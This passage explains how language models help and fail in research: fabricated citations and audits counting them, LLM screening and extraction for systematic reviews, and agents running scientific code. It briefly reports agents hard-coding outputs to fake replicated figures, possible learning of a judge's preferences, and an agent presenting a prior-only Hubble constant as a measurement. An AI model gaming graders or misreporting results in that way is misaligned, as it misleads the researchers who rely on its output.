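A language model may cite work that doesn't exist. Without a search tool, it writes references the way it writes anything else, by predicting plausible text. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that training on human feedback can make this worse by rewarding confident answers and penalising "I don't know".

Invented citations often combine real fragments. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* feature (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), examines a citation to a nonexistent article on single-session mental-health treatment. The supposed lead author has published on a closely related subject, and the co-authors have written papers with them. The journal is real, and the volume number fits the year. The DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, starts like others from the journal but leads nowhere.

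Asking for references seems to trigger the problem. In an audit of ten models, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that did not request any. Among references given on request, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models agreed on the reference. Agreement is a useful filter, but it probably favours famous papers, and it does not show that a paper supports the sentence citing it.

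A reference can also misdescribe a real work. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, got an alert that a paper in a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. Naddaf and Quill report that a co-author of the dental paper traced the error to a suggestion from ChatGPT. People make such mistakes too. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), earlier reviews found errors in about a quarter of references in medical journals.

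The third fault is citing a work that the journal has retracted or whose evidence is unreliable. It is harder to see because the work is real and the reference describes it correctly. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes about 200 papers in which the investigator James Heathers found the same few mistakes, such as "Kolmogorovor" for the mathematician Kolmogorov. Heathers suspects that they are variants of one paper sold by a paper mill, a business that produces papers for paying authors. All of them would pass a check that only confirms a paper exists. Aaron Tay, a university librarian in Singapore, also warns that a researcher may rely on a paper that is later retracted because its own references were fabricated.

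### Two audits of the published literature

Two large audits appeared in May 2026. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a letter to *The Lancet*, examined about 2.5 million biomedical papers dated January 2023 to February 2026 from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a full-text archive. The papers contained 125.6 million references, and the team checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, which points to a record in the main index of biomedical literature.

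Software compared the title in each reference with the title on record for its identifier. Filters removed mismatches caused by formatting, and a language model then screened out others, such as informally shortened titles. The system searched four databases for the remaining titles. The team counted a title as fabricated if it appeared in none of them, and as an ordinary reference error if it appeared under another identifier.

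The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026, and the share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 to one in 277. Most affected papers had only one or two, but in one surgical paper 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers.

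The system's precision was 91% in a masked check of 500 entries. At that rate, about 360 of the 4,046 may not be fabrications. The team did not measure how many fabricated references the system missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, said the letter gave too little detail about its methods (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

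Zhao and colleagues estimated the total number of fake references without deciding whether any individual reference was fake. They took 111 million references from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and a 10% sample of PubMed Central. Their software searched for each title in two large open databases, removed non-academic sources and then searched Google Scholar.

Some genuine references always fail such a search. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the unmatched share was fairly stable, so the team treated that level as ordinary error and counted only the excess:

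*N*ₜ = *R*ₜ × *ε*ₜ

Here *R*ₜ is the number of references in month *t*, and *ε*ₜ is the rise in the unmatched share since November 2022, after adjusting for the venues cited. The results for August 2025 were:

| Collection | Excess share of references | Estimated fabricated references |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

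The data stop in August, so the team projected the remaining months from an exponential growth curve and arrived at 146,932 for 2025. In *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues also describe a manual check of 100 unmatched references from each collection. In all four collections, the share that proved to be fabricated was consistent with the estimates.

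Most of the gap between the audits remains even within the same collection. For PubMed Central, the estimate for August 2025 alone is twice what Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. The most likely reason is that the *Lancet* audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier. A paper that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's number. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article made a similar argument, suggesting that the most blatant fakes are among the 23% of references that the audit excluded. Topaz and colleagues describe those references as mainly websites, books and reports outside the indexed literature, but nobody has counted the fakes among them.

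The audits also count different things. The *Lancet* total consists of references that were searched for individually and not found, while the larger figure includes any rise in unmatched titles. Some of those titles may be real, but reworded so heavily by a model formatting the bibliography that the software cannot match them. The manual check suggests that such cases do not account for most of the rise.

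*Nature*'s own investigation also points to a higher rate than the *Lancet* audit's. Naddaf and Quill worked with the company Grounded AI, whose software screened about 4,000 publications from 2025. The reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and confirmed that 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. That is about 1.6% of the sample, seven times the *Lancet* audit's 2025 rate of one in 458 papers. If the same rate held for all scholarly publications that year, more than 110,000 would contain such a citation.

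Neither audit can show what caused the rise. Topaz and colleagues note that papers written with language models would have started to appear in large numbers in mid-2024, when the rate climbed, but they also mention paper mills and changes in indexing as possible causes. Zhao and colleagues have stronger evidence that language models contributed. They found more fabricated references in arXiv subfields with more AI-style writing, with a correlation of 0.44, and in individual papers with more signs of it. However, AI-text detectors make mistakes, and hurried authors may be more likely to use a model and less likely to check references. Language models are the most plausible main cause of such a sharp rise, but the data cannot show how any particular reference came about, or whether the author was careless or dishonest.

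Peer review catches too few fabricated references. GPTZero, a company that sells software for finding them, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the NeurIPS 2025 conference. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues reported at least 100 fabricated citations. Fortune (2026) reported that at least 53 papers were affected, about 1% of those scanned, although at least three reviewers had read each one. In biology, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references in preprints remained after journal publication. The preprint server arXiv now threatens authors with a one-year ban for submitting unchecked model output, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

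Published counts of fabricated references also depend on how fabrication is defined. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counts real titles with substantially wrong author lists as fabricated, whereas the *Lancet* audit considers only whether the title exists.

### Checking a reference

Each of the three faults needs its own check, and the order below puts the quick ones first.

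1. **Resolve the identifier.** Open the DOI or PubMed number. If it leads nowhere, search for the exact title and then look through the journal's own archive. Naddaf and Quill used this sequence, with a separate category for references that they could not check.
2. **Compare the record.** The title, authors, journal and year should match the publisher's page. Look there for a retraction or correction notice as well.
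3. **Find the supporting passage.** Locate the sentence, table or figure behind the claim, and check that the direction, the numbers and the conditions agree. Save the passage with the reference so that the next person need not search for it again.

Software can do much of the first two steps. Naddaf and Quill mention CheckIfExist, an open-source tool that looks up references in scholarly databases, and bibCheck, which also flags retracted work and is free for scientists at the French research agency CNRS. A person still needs to check whatever is flagged. Of the 100 most suspicious publications in the *Nature* investigation, 22 had genuine references and 13 remained unclear, some because they cited regional journals in other languages.

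A search result doesn't prove that a cited work exists either. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that are there only because other papers cite them. A match should therefore lead to the work itself or to the publisher's record of it.

For the third step, a model can propose the passage, and a simple text search can confirm that it appears word for word in the source. Hirsch and colleagues built this rule into their evaluation. Deciding whether the passage supports the claim still takes judgement, so a person with limited time should start with the references that the main conclusion depends on. In the street-lighting example, Paper A would pass the first two checks because its DOI works and its record matches, but a reader would learn from the passage that the lit trees flowered later.

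## Screening studies and extracting data for a systematic review

A systematic review aims to work out what the evidence as a whole shows, so it has to find every study that meets criteria fixed in advance, whereas a literature search for a single paper can stop once it has found the main earlier results. Many medical guidelines rest on systematic reviews. A review typically takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* (2026), so some are out of date when they appear.

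The review team writes a protocol, searches several databases and removes the records that do not fit. It then copies the data from the remaining studies into a standard form, assesses their quality and combines their results. Language models can help at each stage after the search:

| Stage | What a model does | A typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Screening titles and abstracts | Marks each record "include", "exclude" or "unclear" | Excludes a study whose abstract uses unusual terms |
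| Screening full texts | Checks the whole paper against the criteria | Misreads who took part |
| Extracting data | Fills in the form | Takes a number from the wrong row |
| Judging risk of bias | Answers set questions about flaws in the design | Accepts a vague claim of random assignment |
| Pooling results | Writes code for a weighted average | Weights the studies wrongly |

Thomas and Hair write in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* that "Summarisation is not synthesis". Pooling is a calculation, so a model's description of the included studies in a few paragraphs does not replace it.

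### Screening 5,000 records

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of relevant records a screener keeps. Specificity is the share of irrelevant records it excludes. Suppose a search returns 5,000 records, 100 of them relevant, and a model screens them with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The model keeps 95 relevant records and misses 5, and it also keeps 245 of the 4,900 irrelevant ones.

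| | Kept | Excluded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Irrelevant | 245 | 4,655 | 4,900 |

Somebody will have to spend time reading the 245 irrelevant papers in full, but will then remove them. The five lost studies are among 4,660 excluded records that nobody plans to open again. A random recheck of 200 exclusions has only about a one-in-five chance of finding any of them. The team would have to recheck about 2,100 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

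Overall accuracy hides this problem. The model above classifies 95% of records correctly, but a program that excluded every record would classify 98% correctly.

How much the five missing studies matter depends on why the model excluded them. If they resemble the other 95, the pooled result will hardly change. If the model tends to exclude short abstracts from small trials that found no effect, the review will overstate the benefit.

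### The otto-SR evaluation

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, Arora and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) is the best-known test of this kind of automation. It evaluates otto-SR, a system that uses language models for screening, extraction and risk-of-bias judgements. On 32,357 records from five reviews, otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for graduate-level researchers. In the 5,000-record example, otto-SR would miss about three relevant studies and the researchers about 18, while each would keep around 100 irrelevant ones.

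The team then used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 reviews from one issue of Cochrane's library. The searches returned 146,276 records. The system wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. The new data made the main result statistically significant in two reviews and no longer significant in one. In a conference abstract with the same title, Cao (2026) gives the running time as two days and calls the performance "superhuman".

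The screening figures depend on the original reviews' decisions after full-text reading, which the tests treated as correct. The Cochrane exercise gives a reason to doubt such decisions, although some of the 50 extra studies may have appeared after the original searches. If a review wrongly excluded a study, the test counts a false positive for a model that includes it and no error for a model that also excludes it. The extraction and risk-of-bias tests had a better reference, because blinded adjudicators rechecked the original reviews' entries.

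Two reviewers also took part in the Cochrane exercise, examining every discrepancy and verifying the system's output before the final meta-analyses. The conference abstract leaves out this step. The study is good evidence that otto-SR finds relevant work that review teams miss, but weaker evidence about what the system would produce without human checks. Otto-SR's developers also ran the test themselves.

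Other groups have since tested ordinary models. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* (2026) tested three older ones on five medical and economic reviews. Two of them, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, kept at least 90% of the relevant records in every review and cut the number left to read by 62–97%. Relevance was again judged by human reviewers, and one review had only 20 eligible studies, so missing one would lower the percentage kept by five points.

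### Two people, or a person and a model

Review teams usually have two people screen each record independently, because one person misses too many relevant studies. In a randomised trial by Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 280 volunteers made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, and a lone screener missed 13% of the relevant studies (*Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, 2020).

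*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026), a preregistered study, examines whether a model can replace the second screener. A scoping review maps the existing research on a broad subject, in this case the social meaning of people's gaze. The topic is hard to screen because many papers track eye movements without studying their social meaning.

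Figalová, who led the review, screened 1,131 records. Four trained psychology students split the same records among themselves, and language models screened them all seven times. The team obtained 859 full texts and judged 316 of the papers eligible.

Working alone, Figalová found 82.9% of the eligible papers, the students found 82.3%, and GPT-5.4 found 82.6% when it received the records in files of about 100. When GPT-5.4 received all 1,131 records at once, it found only 66.8%. Gemini 3 showed a similar gap, finding 77.2% with the smaller files and 66.1% with the single file. The study did not vary batch size separately from other factors, so it doesn't prove that the long file caused the losses, but splitting the records is an easy precaution.

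The larger gains came from pairing screeners and keeping a record if either one wanted it. If two screeners' mistakes are independent, the number of papers that both miss should be about *m*₁*m*₂ / *N*, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers that each misses alone and *N* is the number of eligible papers. For Figalová and GPT-5.4 this gives 54 × 55 / 316, or about 9. The table compares that prediction with the results:

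| Pair | Missed by both | Expected if independent | Recall | Records kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figalová and the students | 6 | 10 | 98.1% | 647 |
| Figalová and GPT-5.4 | 9 | 9 | 97.2% | 648 |
| The students and GPT-5.4 | 20 | 10 | 93.7% | 648 |
| GPT-5.4, run twice | 40 | 9 | 87.3% | 548 |

Replacing the students with GPT-5.4 as Figalová's partner lost three papers out of 316. The students spent 27 hours screening, while a GPT-5.4 run needed an estimated 12 to 24 minutes of a person's attention. Running GPT-5.4 a second time was a poor substitute for another reader, because it mostly repeated its own mistakes. But the two runs did disagree on 94 records, 29 of which were eligible papers that only one run had kept.

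These figures favour the human pair in ways that are hard to measure. A paper could count as eligible only if Figalová, the students, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 had kept it at the first stage, so the count leaves out any relevant paper that all four excluded. A later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 of the 209 records that all four had rejected, and on a second look two of those 13 deserved a full reading. Figalová also judged all the full texts by herself, so her understanding of the criteria shaped both her screening and the answers used to score it. This may partly explain why GPT-5.4 did better with her than with the students.

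The case for adding a model is strong when a team can afford only one screener, since the comparison is then between 83% and 97%. The study gives no reason except cost for a team with two screeners to drop one, though a model could still reread what both people excluded.

### Extracting the data

People also make errors, mostly minor, in around 15% of the items they extract, according to *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026). For AI tools, *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, 2025) cites error rates of 4–31% across studies, with a median of 14%.

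In the otto-SR evaluation, which covered 4,495 data points from 495 studies, the system was right 93.1% of the time and the human researchers 79.7%. A tool in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (2026), a case study in health economics, averaged 72.9%. It failed to extract 17.9% of the patient characteristics and got a quarter of the cost figures wrong. Cost figures come with a currency, a year and a treatment period, so a tool has more ways to pick the wrong one.

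Models are especially unreliable when the paper does not report the requested item. Motzfeldt Jensen, Brix Danielsen and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, found that 5.2% of the model's answers were completely false, and that false answers were more common for items the paper had not reported. An extraction form should therefore let the model answer "not reported" and ask for the passage or table cell each number came from.

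Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, propose that one person and one AI tool each extract the data, and that a second person compares the two versions and settles the differences. Measured against data that two people had extracted, the two tools they tested scored between 89% and 92% on the standard accuracy measures and invented about 4% of the data. The second person should notice an invented number, because the first person is unlikely to have recorded the same one.

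### One wrong standard deviation

People and models can both easily make some errors. Suppose a review pools three trials of a blood-pressure drug, each with 100 people on the drug and 100 on a placebo. Compared with the placebo, the drug lowered blood pressure by 6 points in trial A, 5 in trial B and 1 in trial C. The standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ, was 15 in every group.

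Trial C, however, prints its results as an average "± 1.5". That figure is the standard error, which measures how uncertain the average is:

standard error = standard deviation / √*n* = 15 / √100 = 1.5

The model enters 1.5 in the column for standard deviations. The simplest way of pooling weights each trial by 1/*v*, where *v* is the variance of the difference between its two groups:

*v* = SD²/100 + SD²/100

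With the correct standard deviation of 15, *v* is 4.5 for every trial, so each gets a third of the total weight. With the incorrect value of 1.5, *v* for trial C falls to 0.045. Its weight grows a hundredfold, which raises its share of the total from a third to 98%.

| Method | Correct data | With the error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple weighting (fixed-effect) | 4.0 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.4) | 1.1 points (0.7 to 1.5) |
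| Allowing for differences between trials (random-effects) | 4.0 points (1.0 to 7.0) | 3.5 points (−0.1 to 7.2) |

Simple weighting makes a useful drug look nearly useless, and the narrow interval makes this wrong answer look more certain than the right one. Random-effects pooling, here the common DerSimonian–Laird version, assumes that the drug's true effect varies from trial to trial, which makes the weights more equal. The estimate moves less, but its interval now includes zero, so the review would report no statistically significant benefit.

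No software would raise an error, because 1.5 is a valid number, but it is far too small a standard deviation for blood pressure. It would mean that about 95% of patients were within 3 points of the average. A short script can compare standard deviations across trials and flag any that is several times smaller than the rest. Teams should also check the weights before they read the pooled result, since one medium-sized trial with 98% of the weight is a clear sign that something is wrong.

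If the form in this example has 40 items for each of the three trials, the model got 119 of 120 right, but the review still reached the wrong conclusion. A person needs to check the numbers that go into the pooled estimate, even when the tool's average accuracy is high.

### The RAISE guidance

Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis, or RAISE, is a set of recommendations from more than 30 authors at organisations that produce or study reviews. The first version appeared in September 2024, and it has since grown into three papers. In October 2025 Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence jointly endorsed its aims in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025).

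Under the statement, tool developers should publish how the tool works and its terms of use, full reports of how they trained and tested it, and its known strengths, limitations and biases. In their slides, Thomas and Hair add that developers using language models should test a tool on different examples from the ones they used to write its prompts, and check whether it gives stable answers.

Authors may use AI if they can show that it will not weaken the review's methods, and they remain responsible for the result. They should plan its use in the protocol and justify it with evidence from similar reviews, or with a pilot on their own material. The finished review should then report:

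- the tool, its version and the dates of use
- what it did and how the authors validated it
- steps taken to verify its output
- its limitations, and any interest the authors have in it

Review teams must report any use of AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible. They generally don't have to report help with spelling or grammar.

RAISE sets out a series of questions for choosing a tool, which lead to one of three decisions: proceed, proceed with mitigations, or do not proceed. It gives no minimum sensitivity, and Thomas and Hair acknowledge that the field has not agreed on one. Pilots are also usually too small to estimate sensitivity precisely. If a model finds all 30 known relevant studies in a pilot, its true sensitivity could still be about 90%, which would mean missing about ten of every hundred relevant studies.

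Cochrane's group for rapid reviews, which take methodological shortcuts to save time, goes further. Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues tell review authors not to fully automate any step, and recommend AI mainly as a check on a single reviewer, for instance by rereading the abstracts the reviewer excluded. The people in the otto-SR test missed more studies than the system did, which weakens one possible argument for that rule, that people are more thorough. The better arguments are that a person and a model tend to miss different studies, as Figalová's pairing with GPT-5.4 suggests, and that someone has to be accountable for the review.

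Cochrane is now testing the rule in a project called CESAR. According to slides published by the National Academies, the project compares conventional, partly automated and fully automated methods for both stages of screening and for data extraction, using 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. The researchers can drop tools that perform badly and add new ones without starting again, which matters because a model may be obsolete before an ordinary trial of it is complete.

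## Running code, simulators and laboratory instruments

In an AI pipeline, a model has often written the script that calculates a systematic review's pooled estimate. A researcher who would never accept a number from the model's memory may accept one because a program printed it. Program output does deserve more trust, but only as the result of the calculation the script performed, which may not be the one the researcher intended.

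### How a model runs a program

When a model calls a tool to run a script, the scaffold usually starts the script in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the script can reach. When the script stops, the scaffold returns the printed output, any error message and an exit code, which is zero if the script ended normally. The scaffold often shortens long output before the model sees it.

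As with the Fahrenheit readings, nothing in this loop checks whether the result answers the question. Suppose the cherry-tree agent is meant to match each year's flowering date in Kyoto with that year's March temperature, but its script matches the flowering date for 1990 with the temperature for March 1991. The script still fills the table and exits with code zero. Flowering dates and temperatures have both shifted with the climate, so the result would probably still show earlier flowering in warmer years, only more weakly.

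### CMBAgent and the missing setting

Rawat and Flek (2026) measured how often code runs but computes the wrong thing in *Plausible but Wrong*. They tested CMBAgent, an open-source system of cooperating agents for cosmology research. Their first set of tasks used CAMB, a program that simulates the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Given quantities such as the density of matter, CAMB predicts how strongly this radiation varies across the sky.

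Each of the 14 tasks was to calculate a curve with particular settings. Three systems tried every task ten times, for 420 trials in all. One was the language model GPT-4o-mini on its own, with a single attempt at writing the code in each trial. The other two were versions of CMBAgent, one of which could look things up in CAMB's documentation.

A trial scored zero unless it produced a file with at least two columns of numbers and at least 95% of the expected range and number of points. If the file met these requirements, the score was the accuracy of the settings multiplied by the accuracy of the curve, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

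| System | Trials with a file of the right shape | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 9% | about 0 |
| CMBAgent without documentation | 62% | 0.15 |
| CMBAgent with documentation | 96% | 0.85 |

The middle row shows that a successful run can still give a wrong result. In about 47% of all trials, or roughly three quarters of those that produced a usable file, this system got most of the settings right but produced an inaccurate curve. The model had called plausible but wrong functions. It did fairly well on only one task, scoring 0.63, where the form of request was common enough for the model to know without looking it up.

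Giving an agent the manual is therefore an easy and effective precaution. The difference between the first two rows is harder to interpret, because CMBAgent had up to 50 rounds to repair its code and the bare model had none.

Even with the documentation, CMBAgent scored 0.09 on one task and 0.02 on another. The first failure came mainly from one omitted setting. Cosmologists describe the radiation by its strength *C*_ℓ at each value of ℓ, where a larger ℓ means finer detail on the sky. They usually plot a rescaled version:

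*D*_ℓ = ℓ(ℓ + 1) *C*_ℓ / 2π

CAMB returns *D*_ℓ unless the request includes `raw_cl=True`. The task needed *C*_ℓ, and in most trials the agent left the setting out. The size of the resulting error depends on ℓ:

| ℓ | Output divided by the correct value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 |
| 100 | about 1,600 |
| 800 | about 102,000 |
| 2,000 | about 637,000 |

Rawat and Flek put the error at around 100,000-fold, which is the factor near ℓ = 800. Someone who compared only the first row of the file with a trusted value would find a 5% difference and might attribute it to rounding. A plot would not help much either, since the rescaled curve is the familiar textbook one.

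In the other failed task, the agent had to calculate how efficiently astronomers could remove the distortion caused by gravitational lensing. It calculated the efficiency correctly for each angular scale (multipole ℓ), then replaced all the values with their average. The documentation did not specify the units or later processing for either task, so a person would have had to include them in the task description.

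### A Hubble constant from data that cannot measure it

Rawat and Flek also tested CMBAgent's more elaborate mode, which plans a project and criticises its own steps. They gave it four research problems, with five attempts at each. One problem used a table of type Ia supernovae, exploding stars that all reach nearly the same true brightness, so those that look fainter are farther away. The agent had to estimate the share of dark energy in the universe, Ω_Λ, and the universe's present rate of expansion, the Hubble constant *H*₀.

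The supernovae can determine the first quantity but not the second. On the scale astronomers use, where a larger number means a fainter object, a supernova's apparent brightness is

*m* = *M* − 5 log₁₀ *H*₀ + *g*(*z*, Ω_Λ)

Here *M* is its true brightness, *z* is its redshift (how much the expansion has stretched its light), and *g* covers everything else. *M* and *H*₀ affect *m* only through the combination *M* − 5 log₁₀ *H*₀. Raising *H*₀ by 10% lowers *m* by 0.21, and assuming that the supernovae are 0.21 fainter raises it by the same amount. The two changes cancel for every supernova in the table, so any expansion rate fits the data equally well. Measuring *H*₀ requires an independent distance to some of the supernovae. Ω_Λ changes how *m* varies with redshift, so the data can still constrain it.

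Four runs finished, and their estimates of Ω_Λ averaged 0.722, against a published value of 0.720. The runs also reported a Hubble constant as a measurement, although according to Rawat and Flek it only reflected the prior, the range of values that the analysis treated as equally likely before using the data. That range was 50 to 90, so the mean and standard deviation of the prior alone would give "70 ± 11.5". This looks like a cautious measurement because most modern estimates lie between 67 and 74.

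The agent was less at fault than Rawat and Flek sometimes suggest. They call the estimate of *H*₀ an unauthorised addition, but they requested it in the prompt printed in their appendix. Elsewhere they more fairly describe the prompt as deliberately naive. The agent did what they asked without pointing out that the request was impossible. The supplied table also lists distances that already depend on an assumed true brightness. Code that uses those distances without accounting for this would give a much narrower estimate of *H*₀, but that estimate would come from the assumption.

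In a second problem, the agent estimated the mass of dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198. The five answers differed by a factor of almost 800, and none came close to the published value. In three runs, the agent also reported physically unreasonable values for how concentrated the dark matter is, without a warning. Running this analysis twice would have revealed a problem, but repeating the supernova analysis would have been falsely reassuring because every run had the same gap in the data.

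GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do. The failure mechanisms are still relevant, because improvements in models do not change CAMB's default, and no model can extract the Hubble constant from data that do not contain it, though a better model may report that the data do not contain it.

More recently, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) compared stronger agents in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*. They removed single figures from 100 well-known papers in machine learning and AI for science and asked agents to reproduce them within an hour. They also trained a fairly small model, Faraday, to direct a coding agent based on GPT-5.5. Faraday beat both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 60% of the tasks from the scientific papers, which it had not seen in training.

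Falck and colleagues describe Faraday as tending to implement the mechanism behind a result, while the other agents were more likely to hard-code outputs, writing the expected behaviour directly into the program. Hard-coded output can produce a convincing figure without testing anything, so the model judge that graded the attempts could read and rerun the code as well as compare the figures. Faraday learned from that judge's scores, so some of its lead may come from learning the judge's preferences, but human experts also rated it higher on attempts where the judge scored it higher.

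### Twelve ways to run one analysis

A program can do exactly what its author intended and still give a different answer from the published one, because the paper leaves some choices open. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, gave agents 14 astronomy papers and asked them to reproduce the published results from public data. The team looked most closely at a 2022 paper by Rix and colleagues about old stars near the centre of the Milky Way.

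Every run confirmed the main finding, that stars with few heavy elements are concentrated towards the centre, but the numbers were harder to reproduce. The paper's stated selection rule gave nearly 30,000 stars, but the published analysis used about 18,000 to 20,000. The agents also failed to match the published spread of the stars around the centre, about 2.7 kiloparsecs (roughly 9,000 light years).

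The team identified three choices that the paper did not settle. The sample could be defined in three ways, and there were two ways to treat the part of the sky near the plane of the galaxy and two ways to treat a known bias in the distances. Analyses using all 12 combinations ran successfully and gave answers from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, but only one answer was about 2.70.

A small bias in measured parallax can cause a large error in distance. The Gaia satellite measures parallax, the slight apparent movement of a star as the Earth goes around the Sun. A star's distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by its parallax in milliarcseconds, a very small unit of angle. A star 8 kiloparsecs away, about as far as the centre of the galaxy, has a parallax of 0.125 milliarcseconds. If the measurement is 0.02 too low, the calculated distance is 1 / 0.105, or 9.5 kiloparsecs, which is 19% too far. The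 same bias changes the calculated distance of a star at 1 kiloparsec by only 2%.

The paper by Rix and colleagues states the correction of +0.02 and cites its source. The agents had read the number but did not connect it with the later calculation until the 12 results showed how much it mattered. An experienced astronomer would probably have applied it without being told.

One match among 12 is weak evidence that the agents found the original method. If 12 results fell at random between 2.16 and 3.53, at least one would land within 0.05 of 2.70 about 60% of the time. Wang, Qi and colleagues fixed the list of analyses in advance and compared the results with the published value only after running them all. An agent told to reproduce 2.7 could have stopped at the first match and reported success, which is one danger of selecting among runs.

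The other 13 papers came from *Nature*. In 11 of them, the audit found at least one point where an independent analyst would have to make a choice that the paper did not settle. One paper, for example, seemed to give the number of simulations as 330 in the text and as 1,000 and 200 in two parts of a figure. Two rounds of analysis with different models produced the list of these points, and a human expert reviewed it. The team warns that they are not confirmed errors, since some may come from faulty text extraction or missing supplementary files. The paper describing the audit does not name the models it used, so readers cannot tell whether the strongest current ones would have made the connection with the parallax correction.

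### The same mistake in run after run

A medical study had a better reference to work from, because the original researchers had released their data and code. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) used 12 years of treatment records for neovascular macular degeneration, an eye disease, from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the data in three modes, Chat, Code and Cowork, which differ in how much autonomy they give the model.

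The study had 27 runs. In nine, the agent only proposed research questions. In another nine, it received the aims, wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out. In the last nine, the researchers gave it a detailed plan, and one of these runs failed completely.

When the agent wrote its own plan, all six runs in Chat and Code and one of the three in Cowork analysed 5,794 eyes for the first outcome instead of the correct 5,978. The study traced the missing 184 to a strict inequality, the kind of error made by coding "greater than" where the definition requires "greater than or equal to". Three separate runs in the same mode gave the same wrong count, so their agreement was not evidence that the count was right.

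The main result did not reveal the error either, because the median time for an eye to reach good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run, with or without the missing eyes. A reviewer who compared only the median with the published one would have approved every one of these runs. In a separate test without the data, the model could recall the published total of 5,978, but it never used that total to check its own count.

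A good plan did not always lead to correct code. The agent's most detailed plan said to leave the number of injections out of the statistical model, but the code included it. That code gave a hazard ratio of 1.329 for starting vision, compared with 1.434 in the reference. A hazard ratio compares how quickly an outcome occurs in different groups, and 1 means no difference. The least detailed plan led to code that used the right number of eyes and gave a ratio of 1.427.

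With the researchers' plan, seven of the eight completed runs now had the right number of eyes. The plan also told the agent to leave out the number of injections and explained why, yet every completed run included it. The study suggests that models include what a plan calls for more reliably than they leave out what it tells them to omit. The evidence is one instruction in one dataset, but reading the formula in the code line by line is an easy way to catch such errors.

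In the most misleading run, the Cowork agent wrote the analysis in Python instead of R, the language of the original, and divided the patients' histories into too many intervals. The table grew to 83,088 rows, compared with 35,949 in the reference. The concordance, which measures how often a model ranks pairs of patients in the right order, rose from 0.749 to 0.867, which a researcher might have taken for an improvement. The run also reversed the direction of another result, and the agent wrote in its summary that better starting vision was "paradoxically" associated with a shorter period of good vision.

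None of the original runs tested the assumptions behind the statistical model. When the researchers later asked for these tests, the agent carried them out in 17 of 18 runs. The tests showed that the published analysis violated one of its own assumptions and had not accounted for eyes belonging to the same patient. So when the agent's results matched the reference, it had reproduced the published analysis along with its faults.

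The study covers one agent and one dataset that people had already cleaned. Real hospital records would give an agent more opportunities to make mistakes.

### A-Lab and automated laboratories

With laboratory instruments, software often has to interpret the signal before anyone knows what the experiment made. The best-known dispute over such an interpretation concerns A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. Robots mixed powders, heated them and measured the products with X-rays, and software identified what had formed. The review *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials* gives the original claim as 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

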